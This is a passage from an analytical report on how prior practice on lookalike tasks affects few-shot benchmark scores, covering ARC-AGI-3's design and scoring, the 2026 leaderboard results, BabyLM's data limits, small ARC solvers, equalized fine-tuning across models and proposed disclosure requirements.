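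Researchers outside the companies could run the experiment on an open-weight model with a newly invented puzzle format. They would write a generator for the format, train one copy of the model on its puzzles and a second copy on something else, then test both on hand-made puzzles in that format and on puzzles in unfamiliar formats. The results would give a first estimate of how much a developer can gain from lookalike tasks when the model had not seen the format before training on them. They would not show how many points practice on ARC added to any closed model's score.

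## Making the hidden tasks differ from the public ones

Benchmark designers can't control what companies train their models on, but they can choose what the hidden tasks contain. ARC Prize made the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2 a fair sample of the hidden ones, so a developer who generated training tasks like the public ones was also preparing for the hidden ones. The main attempt to prevent this is ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, whose designers deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that other designers will have to do the same if they want to test true generalization.

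### Games without instructions

In the official test, the prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that it should give one action per turn, but it doesn't explain anything about the game itself. Grid puzzles come with fixed demonstrations, but here the player chooses what to observe next by choosing what to try, so the test limits the number of actions instead of the number of examples.

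The designers tried to make the games rely on no prior knowledge except Core Knowledge, which here includes simple physics such as gravity and bouncing. The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of real objects such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". The designers also avoided similarities with existing video games. They publish only four-character codes such as ls20 and keep the games' informal names secret, since a name could give away the goal.

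### How the hidden games differ

ARC-AGI-2 has 1,120 public tasks and 240 hidden ones. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, of which 55 are semi-private and 55 fully private. The public games are meant to show the format, not to train on. They are easier than the hidden ones for both people and AI, and they leave out many of the hidden games' mechanics, which are rules about how the game world behaves, such as a block sliding until it hits a wall. The hidden games also combine mechanics more deeply.

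This choice makes gaps between public and hidden scores harder to interpret. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones in July 2026. The model may have been trained on the public games, or the hidden games may have been harder, as intended.

The designers' novelty test flags two games if one program can solve both in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. This is more lenient than it sounds. A program that solves both games also solves each of them, so it can't be shorter than the shortest solution to either one. Suppose the shortest solution to each game is 100 lines. The joint program then needs at least 100 lines, which is already half the combined length, so the test would flag the pair only if a single 100-line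 program solved both. If the games shared 80 lines of logic, the joint program would need 120 lines. That is only 40% shorter than two separate solutions, so the games would pass, although practice on one would surely help with the other.

People rarely write the shortest possible program, so in practice a joint solution may save more lines and the test may catch somewhat looser resemblances, but it is still a test for near-duplicates.

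### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 scores a solver by how few actions it needs compared with people playing the game for the first time. For each level, the designers ranked the people who finished it by their number of actions and took the middle one as the human baseline. With an even number of people, they took the slower of the middle two. If h is the baseline and a is the solver's number of actions, then:

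level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (h ÷ a)²

If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%. Squaring the ratio penalizes extra actions more heavily, so a solver that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% instead of 50%. The 115% limit prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* also squares the limit, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. The formula in *Schema* (2026), a paper on a harness for these games, also has a maximum of 115%.

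Each level of a game is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. Suppose a game has six levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions, and a model finishes the first two in 10 actions each and the next two in 20 each, then gets stuck. The levels that took 20 actions earn a quarter of their weight. The weights add up to 21, so the model's score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 21, or about 23%. The game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 48% here. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

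To save money, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. In an official test, the model in the 10-against-100 example would stop at 50 actions and earn nothing for that level. The ARC Prize Foundation considers the effect on scores negligible, because finishing that slowly would earn less than 4% of the level's score anyway. This is true of the level itself, but a stopped model also never reaches the later levels, which are worth more.

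A score of 100% is well above what most people achieve. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

The action count covers both exploring the game and carrying out a plan. It excludes reasoning, tool calls and everything that happened before the first move. In an invented example, a person needs 40 actions for a level, 25 to work out the rules and 15 to win. An AI needs 45 actions to work out the rules and 15 to win, so it scores (40 ÷ 60)², or 44%. Its developer then trains it on a thousand generated games, and it learns to guess more quickly what a new control is likely to do. It now needs 25 actions to work out the rules and scores 100%, with none of the training games included in its action count.

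The 115% limit also hides a possible sign that a model already knew a game. A model that knew the rules and won in 15 actions would get the same 115% as one that learned them from scratch and took 37. Researchers looking for familiar games would do better to examine the action counts. The Foundation has estimated how few actions each game needs once the player fully understands it. A model that regularly came close to that number on its first attempt, with hardly any exploration, would either be very lucky or have prepared for similar games.

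### Discounting systems built for the test

The official leaderboard is meant to show how close general-purpose models are to human-level intelligence, so the Foundation wants it to exclude gains from preparing specifically for ARC-AGI-3. The Foundation distinguishes two kinds of preparation. In the first, a developer uses knowledge of the public games to build a system that does well on them. To show how easy this is, the Foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. For this reason, the official leaderboard never includes public scores.

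In the second, a developer prepares a system for this type of game in general, by training it on generated games that resemble the test or by writing game strategies into its harness. The Foundation responded by giving every model the same short prompt and no tools. Developers of special harnesses can report their own scores, which the Foundation doesn't normally verify, on a separate community leaderboard.

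The decision to exclude such harnesses rested partly on an early experiment. The Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games, then tested these harnesses on all 25. On a version of the game TR87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

The Foundation concluded that gains from a harness on familiar games do not carry over to unfamiliar ones. The example supports a weaker claim, because neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games the Foundation names as the researchers' targets. A harness built for other games apparently helped enormously on one new game and not at all on another. The model's score of 97.1% shows that it could read the screen and use the controls well enough to win, so its score of 0% must have had another cause.

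ARC Prize runs the tests itself, so it can enforce the rule on harnesses, but it has no comparable way to enforce a rule against training on lookalike games. A company could train its model on a million of them and then submit it through an ordinary API without a harness. ARC Prize promises only to discount such training "to the extent possible", and it can't tell from the test how much there was.

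### New instances and new rules

Changing a task's surface is much easier than changing its rule. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) measures how differently solvers respond to the two kinds of change. A solver receives a stream of 200 grid puzzles, eight for each of 25 rules from the ARC-AGI-1 training set. Hodel's generators produce the puzzles, and a new seed changes the input but not the rule.

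For each puzzle, the solver can submit an answer or ask for a demonstration. It loses one point for every wrong answer and every demonstration, and 16 for an unsolved puzzle. The solver may keep notes, programs or changes to its weights from one puzzle to the next.

After the stream, Lenton and colleagues freeze the solver and test it on 100 new instances of the 25 rules and on 100 puzzles whose rules were not in the stream. They compare its costs with those of a version that remembers nothing between puzzles. The table shows the percentage that each of three solvers saved.

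| Model | What it keeps | Saving on new instances of known rules | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | A program for each rule | 65% | 3% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | A program for each rule | 81% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Changes to its weights | 57% | 29% |

Both savings from programs on new rules are too small to distinguish from zero. A solver that has stored the right program for a rule can run it on any new input, but the program is useless for a different rule. If the hidden set had contained only new instances of the same rules, these solvers would have looked like excellent learners.

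The third solver did improve on new rules. It learned by imitating the moves of GLM, a stronger model, so some of its improvement came from GLM's skill. The new puzzles also came from ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set, which belongs to the same series as the practice puzzles. Such practice can help with unfamiliar rules as long as they come from a similar source.

Anyone can get all the tasks in the public version and programs that solve them. To verify outside submissions, Lenton and colleagues therefore run the solver's code on a private set of 50 new rules, half for the stream and half for the test of new rules. They screened these rules against 400 existing solvers and 1,920 public tasks, a number that matches the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 combined, counting twice the many that appear in both. Screening can catch rules that existing programs already solve, but not rules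 that a developer has generated in private.

Continual-ARC changes the rules but keeps the familiar grid format. ARC-AGI-3 also changes the range of mechanics, so it is the better test of whether this kind of design can resist practice.

### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, no leading model scored more than 0.5% on the semi-private games. By December, one had scored 100%. The table gives some of the results. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon come from Faisal's account of ARC Prize's December 4 announcement.

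| Model | When (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By December | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for all models. A provider adapter uses the memory features of that provider's API. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the standard harness, 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

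With the adapter, ARC-AGI-3 has almost no room left to distinguish the best models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. A model can need more actions than people on a few levels and still score close to 100%, because a level can earn up to 115%, which offsets weaker levels in the same game.

Systems in the offline competition also improved. The winner of a 2025 preview contest scored 12.58% with a small network that learned which actions would change the screen. The 2026 winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. The preview had only three hidden games, so the scores are not directly comparable. Faisal reports that the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 is still unclaimed.

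Tufa Labs won on the fully private games, so leaks through an API can't explain its score. But competitors can prepare for this type of game as much as they like, so the result does not show how well an unprepared system would do.

### Memory between moves

OpenAI blamed its models' early scores largely on the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

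OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one turn to the next, and it turned on compaction, which has the model summarise the record when it grows too long instead of losing the beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth of its previous length.

The Decoder compared OpenAI's 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and described the Opus 5 score as four times the previous record. That record was the 7.8% on the semi-private games, so the Opus 5 score almost certainly comes from those games too. If so, the comparison favours OpenAI, because its 38.3% came from the easier public games.

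Chollet accepted OpenAI's general point. He considered API settings fair if a company offered them to every customer and had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3, but he considered a harness designed for the benchmark unfair. He acknowledged that companies using different settings may be hard to compare, but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reports the settings and the cost.

It seems fair to let models keep their earlier reasoning during the test. ARC-AGI-3 compares them with human testers, who remembered what they had just been thinking. OpenAI also trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, so a harness that removes it tests them under unusual conditions. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies, though, and a model that writes good notes can partly make up for the lost reasoning.

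GPT-6 Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort fit this account.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Thinking longer on each turn greatly improved the model's results when it didn't have its earlier reasoning, but made almost no difference when it did. Thinking longer also reduced the total cost, because the model finished the games in fewer actions.

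The Next Web's headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far. If the adapter were responsible for the 99.9%, it should have worked similarly well for an earlier model, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with the same kind of memory on easier games. Memory added about 36 points to Astra's score at maximum effort, while replacing Sol with Astra on the standard harness added about 55.

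The Next Web also reports that the score changed from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% in OpenAI's published announcement. ARC Prize's results include both 98.6% and 99.9%, at different effort settings, so OpenAI may have switched from reporting the maximum setting to reporting the best-scoring one. A difference this small could easily be chance.

The best open systems have their own methods for storing what they learn. In Frieder's system, which scored 75.56% on the competition's live leaderboard, each agent tests its ideas about a game with short series of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts to files, which remain available when the model's context fills up. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games, so anything the system learned about a particular game during the test was in its context or its files.

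### General ability or practice

Memory can't explain why scores on the standard harness rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in less than nine months. Either the models got better at learning unfamiliar games in general, or their developers had trained them on similar games, or both.

The models clearly learn some things during the test. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. In one game, its notes recorded the current level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms. Earlier practice could not have supplied these details, because the model had not seen the game before. But it could have learned to make such notes from programming, generated games or both.

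Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but said the key question was how robust this ability is. He also objected that outsiders know little about how the system works. Both points matter for judging what Astra learned from practice. If it can build such models only for small grid worlds with a few controls, it has probably learned the format, whereas success on very different kinds of problem would mean it has learned something more general.

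Harness developers had shown earlier in 2026 how effective this approach could be. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's mechanics as a program, check the program's predictions against what happened, and use the program to plan. They reported about 99% on the public games with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. When a game scored poorly, they reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. This raises the total somewhat, but it would be hard to get from 13% to 95% that way alone.

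Public results like these are weak evidence of performance on hidden games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) also reports scores near the maximum and warns that they apply only to the public set. Its researchers hid the benchmark's name and the games' codes from the models, but two of the models came out after the games were public and might still have recognised them from their appearance. Researchers keep using the public games because, as *Schema* explains, ARC Prize does not release the hidden ones for general academic use.

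The Foundation predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would eventually end up inside the models. Astra's symbolic notes look like an example. This makes it harder to discount preparation, because a strategy that the leaderboard excludes when it is part of a harness may count as general ability once a company trains it into the weights.

No public evidence shows whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trained on generated ARC-AGI-3 games. They had the same motives to do so as with the grid puzzles. OpenAI advertised the 99.9% score when it released GPT-6 Astra, and generated games could also help train agents in general.

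General improvement probably explains most of the 2026 results. ARC Prize connects them with the same year's advances in mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Practice on puzzle games would not have produced those advances. However, the models have read centuries of theory relevant to mathematicians' problems. Success in mathematics shows strong reasoning, but it is weaker evidence that a model can work out unfamiliar rules from a few observations.

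Using different games in the hidden set rules out some explanations for a perfect score there. A model can't reach 100% by remembering the public games or replaying their solutions. Practice on close variants of the public games should not be enough either, since many of the hidden mechanics do not appear in the public games.

But the hidden games are out-of-distribution only relative to the public ones, and the measurement depends on how much they differ from the games a developer trained on. Suppose the hidden games use 200 mechanics, and the public games show 20 of them. A developer who only varies the public games covers at most a tenth of the hidden mechanics. Another developer has a language model invent 5,000 games from the same published ingredients, such as objects, collisions, gravity and symmetry, and covers 150 of the 200. The second developer's model has then trained on most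 of the hidden mechanics, even though no hidden game has leaked. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the companies can supply the real ones.

As with the grid puzzles, a test in a different format would help. ARC Prize could use games with different controls and a different kind of display, made by a designer who had no part in ARC-AGI-3.

### What another new format costs

A new format catches developers unprepared only once. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports more than a million games played, and ARC Prize records every AI run together with the model's reasoning. These records help explain why models fail, but anyone preparing a model for the games could also learn from them. By Faisal's count, 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries to the two 2026 competitions, so many people now know how to build a system for these games.

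Designers also have no agreed way to measure how much a new test differs from the public tasks. They can compare the lengths of programs, count shared mechanics or ask people whether two games feel alike, but these methods may give conflicting results. The most relevant measure would be how much a model's score on the hidden games improves after training on the public ones, but the result would depend on the model and the training method.

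If the hidden games are harder than the public ones as well as different, it is harder to tell which of the two caused a drop in a model's score. Scoring every level against human players only partly corrects for the added difficulty, because levels that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a model.

Each version has also required more human work. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* describes the game studio that the Foundation set up for ARC-AGI-3. The Foundation's paper names 17 developers in its acknowledgements. The studio wrote its own game engine after finding the commercial engine Unity too slow to work with. The designers often found it harder to think of a new game than to program it.

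The Foundation then tested 414 candidate games on 486 people to find out whether people could play them. The testers made 2,893 attempts and played for about 428 hours, or about three hours of recorded play for each of the 135 games in the final benchmark. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each game they finished. When too few people could finish a game, its developer watched recordings to see where they got stuck, and revised it.

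All this work kept the best scores below 10% until July and below 50% until September. If the models really did become better at learning new games, the higher scores reflect the progress the benchmark was meant to measure. But the test takes so much work to build and lasts only about six months, so replacing it every year is expensive. Testing a single model can cost tens of thousands of dollars more.

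### ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize is developing the next version, ARC-AGI-4, and hopes to release it in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. Case and Danger describe it as a test of open-ended innovation.

Developers would find it harder to arrange practice for such a test if nobody could say in advance what a good answer looks like, but the organisers would find it harder to score for the same reason. If a program can recognise a good invention, a developer can use a similar program to generate and grade millions of practice attempts. Otherwise, the organisers will need human judges for every test and will have to show that the judges agree.

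## Limiting or equalising prior practice

An organiser who can't keep inventing new kinds of test can try to control what happens before the test. They can fix the training data, give every model the same practice, or make developers report what they trained on. They can also test each solver with different numbers of demonstrations, which helps to show how much it already knew.

### A limit on training words

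The BabyLM Challenge is an annual competition to train language models on roughly as much text as a person encounters while growing up. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) limits the training text to 100 million words in the main track and 10 million in a smaller one. Entrants may train a model on the same text more than once, but the total, counting repeats, can't exceed a billion words in the main track or 100 million in the smaller one. The organisers added this second limit in 2025, after entrants with more computing power tended to score higher in the previous competition.

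The word limit would mean little if an entrant could copy what a much larger model had learned from trillions of words. The 2026 rules let entrants use another model as a teacher, but they restrict what it can pass on:

- Everything the teacher writes for the entrant's model counts towards the word limit.
- In the main track, the entrant's model can write at most 100 million words for the teacher to read, and the teacher can return at most 100 million numerical scores.
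- The entrant's model can't use the teacher's weights, its internal states, its way of splitting text into tokens or the probabilities it gives to possible next words.
- An entrant who wants to use those probabilities has to count all the teacher's own training words.

The ban on probabilities matters because probabilities carry far more information than text. If a model has a vocabulary of 16,384 words, a single written word conveys at most 14 bits. The teacher model's full prediction for the same position is a list of 16,384 numbers, which includes the probability it assigned to every alternative. Training a small model on such lists, known as distillation, can transfer a lot of skill from relatively little text.

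The rules still don't limit how much text a teacher model has been trained on. A teacher trained on trillions of words can write 100 million unusually instructive ones, and only those 100 million count towards the limit. *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025), the previous year's call, allowed entrants to produce their 100 million words in any legal way, including with another model. This may not have mattered much so far, since Gul and colleagues report that none of the 2025 entries in a separate track for learning from a teacher beat the best ordinary entries.

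On ARC, a model that had practised on a million puzzles could pick out the thousand most useful ones for a smaller model. An organiser who wanted to limit the smaller model's practice would have to count all million puzzles, or allow only puzzles from an approved list.

### ARC systems trained on little data

Some researchers have chosen to work on ARC without large collections of generated puzzles. The table gives their scores on the public evaluation sets. The neural networks had two attempts at each test input.

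| System | What it trained on | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | The puzzle it is solving | 20% | – |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Public ARC tasks and 160 ConceptARC tasks, with 1,000 altered copies of each | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Vakde's transformer | Public ARC and ConceptARC tasks, with fewer altered copies | 44% | 7% |
| AlexNot | Nothing | – | 13.33% |

CompressARC (Liao and Gu, 2025, *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*) has the strictest limit on prior practice of the three neural networks. It starts each puzzle with only 76,000 random weights and trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone, without the test answer. The network learns to turn random noise into the puzzle's grids. Training penalises both errors in the known grids and the amount of information the network stores about the puzzle. To keep both low, the network has to find regularities, which Liao and Gu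 expect to fill in the missing grid correctly.

In one puzzle, light blue lines divide the grid into boxes, and the colour of each side box depends on its direction from the centre. CompressARC had copied the lines after 50 training steps. After 350, it had the right colour for each direction, but the edges were still untidy. By 1,500, it usually produced the correct grid. It could only have learned the colour scheme from the demonstrations.

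But CompressARC has built-in knowledge. Liao and Gu designed the network to treat rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of a puzzle alike, and gave it operations such as shifting a pattern by one cell. They used the public training puzzles to improve this design. A standard image-processing network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved only 0.75% of the evaluation tasks. Much of CompressARC's 20% therefore depends on what its designers knew about ARC, which would be among the priors in Chollet's formula.

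Case and Danger's AlexNot uses pattern detectors that contain hand-written versions of Core Knowledge. It solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $0.000035 each, while the Tiny Recursive Model solved about nine. The difference could be due to chance, but the result shows that a limit on training examples can miss the most important preparation. Such a limit also gives developers more reason to put their knowledge of the test into the program.

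*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduces the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and revises its answer up to 16 times. For ARC-AGI-1, it trained on 960 tasks and on rotated, reflected, recoloured and shifted copies of them, with no generated rules. Training took about three days on four high-end processors. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer to almost the same score in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card.

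Researchers can compare learning methods more directly when the training data is fixed. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2 using the same tasks and the same kinds of altered copies as its baseline, so the 5-point gain on ARC-AGI-1 can't come from more puzzles. The paper also mentions URM, which reached 53.8% and 16.0% but used a larger network and went through the data twice as many times. BabyLM's limit on the total text processed in training is meant to prevent models from gaining an advantage through extra passes.

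These scores are far below the 93.8% that Claude Fable 5.2 achieved on ARC-AGI-2. The gap shows how much of the leading models' performance depends on prior experience, at least with present methods. That experience includes mathematics, code and ordinary text, so the gap does not isolate the effect of practice on similar puzzles.

### What "no pretraining" can hide

The Tiny Recursive Model is a simplified version of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient released in 2025. Sapient reported that HRM, with 27 million parameters and only 1,000 training tasks, scored 41% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* gives HRM's scores on the semi-private sets as 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize did not think the 9-point drop on ARC-AGI-1, which could be due to chance, showed serious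 overfitting.

HRM trained on demonstrations from 960 tasks, 400 of which were the evaluation tasks themselves. The training data did not include the test answers, so this was not leakage. But unlike most few-shot solvers, HRM receives no demonstrations during the test, only the test input and a code that identifies the task. It can therefore attempt only tasks whose codes and demonstrations it has already trained on.

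ARC Prize retrained HRM on only the 400 evaluation tasks, leaving out the other 560, and it still scored 31%. ARC Prize concluded that most of HRM's performance came from learning the particular tasks it was tested on, much as CompressARC does. On this view, HRM's training is a form of test-time training. Chollet and colleagues therefore list HRM, the Tiny Recursive Model and CompressARC as "zero-pretraining" methods.

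The label is misleading for the first two, because they train on all the test tasks together. When HRM solves one puzzle, it has also trained on the demonstrations of 399 others from the same distribution. ARC Prize acknowledged this and guessed that HRM would score about 21% if it trained on each puzzle separately, but did not run the experiment. Vakde ran the experiment with the small transformer, and the score fell from 44% to 20%. If HRM behaves similarly, about half of its score depends on training on other puzzles.

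The altered copies also make it harder to say how much a system has practised. Each of HRM's "1,000 tasks" had up to 1,000 versions, although ARC Prize found that 300 versions worked almost as well. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that the Tiny Recursive Model trained for about 750,000 steps of 768 examples each, or about 576 million examples counting repeats. The Kaggle competition's time limit allows only about a hundredth of that, but entrants can train as much as they like before they submit.

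The Tiny Recursive Model's count of 7 million parameters leaves out a separate list of 512 numbers that the model learns for every version of every task. With 960 tasks and 1,000 versions of each, these lists could total about 490 million numbers. Vakde objects that this makes the model more like a lookup table. The objection has some merit, although the model still has to learn the lists for the test tasks from those tasks' demonstrations.

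Vakde wants ARC Prize to forbid synthetic data on its first two benchmarks and use them to measure sample efficiency. ARC Prize could enforce this for small systems. A single run that trained HRM and tested it on ARC-AGI-1 took just over nine hours and cost $148.50. If organisers supplied the data and ran all the training, an entrant could not bring in weights from earlier practice. The organisers would still have to read the code, because it could contain a puzzle generator or a stock of compressed puzzles. They could not repeat the training of a leading commercial model.

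### Giving every model the same practice

If organisers can't prevent practice, they can give more of it to the models that have had less. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tried this on 56 open language models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, using the arithmetic test GSM8K and the multiple-choice exam MMLU, both described earlier.

They first estimated how much better newer models did than older ones trained with the same computing power. In simplified form, they fitted this equation to the scores:

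accuracy = chance level + a × (log of training compute, above a threshold) + b × (1 for a newer model, 0 for an older one)

The number b is the newer models' lead over older ones after allowing for computing power. "Newer" meant trained after November 2023, around when developers began to describe adding question-and-answer material to their early training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same practice set for each benchmark and fitted the equation again. For MMLU, the set had about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K it had about 600,000 mathematics problems.

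They checked the method using only older models. They gave copies of these models extra practice to create an artificial lead, then tried to remove that lead in the same way. The table gives the leads in percentage points.

| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Practised copies over unpractised older models | 8.6 | 22.3 |
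| The same, after equal further practice | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The newer models' lead disappeared almost completely. Models with more training compute still did clearly better, so the test had not become too easy to tell models apart. Before the extra training, Qwen 1.5 looked better than Llama 2 and Pythia with the same amount of compute. Afterwards, none of the three was clearly ahead.

Another experiment suggests that some of this practice made newer models better at answering multiple-choice questions without teaching them more science. It used ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. The newer models had no lead when the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the possible answers, but they led by 12 points when the same questions listed the options and the model had to choose one. Training all the models on other multiple-choice questions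 reduced that lead to 1.4 points.

Giving every model the same additional practice can cancel an earlier advantage because practice has diminishing returns, even though the models that practised earlier still have more practice in total. Suppose 100,000 practice puzzles raise a model's score from 40% to 60%, and further puzzles add nothing. If an unpractised model and one that has already trained on 100,000 puzzles each train on another 100,000, both will score 60%. If the extra puzzles still helped the practised model, it would keep some of its lead. Nobody has established how many puzzles would be enough for ARC.

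Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the idea to 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they did the following:

1. Fine-tune every model on the same training examples, using three different learning rates.
2. Keep the version of each model that does best on a separate validation set.
3. Score those versions on the test set and rank them.

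They then compared the rankings from different benchmarks using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 without the training to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, so did the share of model pairs on which two benchmarks agreed, from about 76% to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, agreement with the other benchmarks rose from a poor 0.23 to 0.74.

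This suggests that much of the original disagreement came from uneven preparation. Zhang and colleagues say the adjusted score measures a model's potential, meaning how well it can do once trained for the task. The score is useful to a company choosing a model to adapt.

If every model practised on the same 100,000 ARC-like puzzles, the comparison between models would be fairer, but all of them would then recognise many of the rules. Equal practice can show which model does best after preparation, but a few-shot benchmark is supposed to measure which would learn fastest without it. A researcher could partly fix this by giving the models equal practice on a puzzle format they had probably not met, and recording how many practice puzzles each one needs to reach a given score.

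Equal practice is also hard to arrange for closed models. Zhang and colleagues blame some companies for not making it easy for outsiders to fine-tune their models. Companies that do offer fine-tuning may control the settings, so two models that receive the same puzzles may not receive equivalent training. The choice of training data could also favour one type of model. For example, a practice set containing only answers would suit reasoning models badly, as Nguyen and Trinh found.

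Equalising practice takes considerable computation, even for open models. Zhang and colleagues had to produce 1,464 adapted models, one for each combination of model and benchmark, and limited themselves to models with at most 14 billion parameters. They think more consistent rankings would let researchers use fewer benchmarks, which would offset some of the extra computation.

### What developers would have to report

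Researchers who study animal intelligence face a similar problem, since an animal may solve a puzzle only because it has solved similar ones before. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which adapted tests of animal cognition for AI, pointed out that these researchers interpret a result in light of the animal's previous training. Likewise, if two developers use different learning methods and different training tasks, the test compares the combinations of method and training, not the methods alone.

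A useful report on a few-shot score would include at least the following:

- the number of lookalike tasks in training, and how many different rules they covered
- the number of altered copies, and how many examples the model saw in total, counting repeats
- the source of the tasks, including any public evaluation tasks that served as models for them
- whether the training data included worked solutions, and which model wrote them
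- the score of the same model trained without the lookalike tasks

The separate counts are necessary because any one of them can mislead. A report on the Tiny Recursive Model could accurately give the size of its training set as either 960 tasks or 576 million examples. Descriptions in words can be just as vague. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026) reports 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1 for a network trained "solely on ARC data". The phrase alone leaves unclear whether examples from a generator built around the public puzzles would count as ARC data.

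The last item on the list is the most informative, but also the most expensive because the developer has to train a second model. The developer could run the comparison on a smaller model instead, although the effect might differ at full size.

Some developers already check for overlap between training tasks and benchmarks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for copied passages, near-duplicates and close paraphrases. Like the search of TinyGSM's questions, this check would not catch new tasks of the same type as those in the benchmarks.

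BabyLM requires entrants to submit a description of any dataset they build themselves, with a link to the data. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) points out that the word count would not be enough, because it doesn't document what outside teachers contributed.

ARC Prize gets some disclosure indirectly. It considers outside systems like HRM for verification only if they are open source. The winners of its competition must publish their work, which is how other researchers could count NVARC's puzzles. But an entrant who builds on another company's model can't report what that company trained on. No evaluator of the leading commercial models appears to have required a count of training tasks that resemble the test in 2026.

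A requirement would be hard to check. Anyone can inspect an open dataset, but checking a closed model would require an auditor with access to the company's training records. The auditor would also need a definition of a lookalike task. A generated ARC puzzle clearly is one, but a company could reasonably disagree about a general collection of logic puzzles that includes some on grids.

Voluntary disclosure can also hurt honest developers, as the dispute over o3 showed, while a company that says nothing avoids such arguments. If evaluators required the same report from everyone and published "not disclosed" beside the scores of those who refused, readers could at least see which developers had withheld the information.

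### Scores with more and fewer demonstrations

An organiser can learn something about a solver's practice without the developer's cooperation by varying the number of demonstrations. A single score shows how well the solver does with one number of demonstrations, such as three. Scores with one, two, four and eight show how well it does with only one and how much it improves as more are added.

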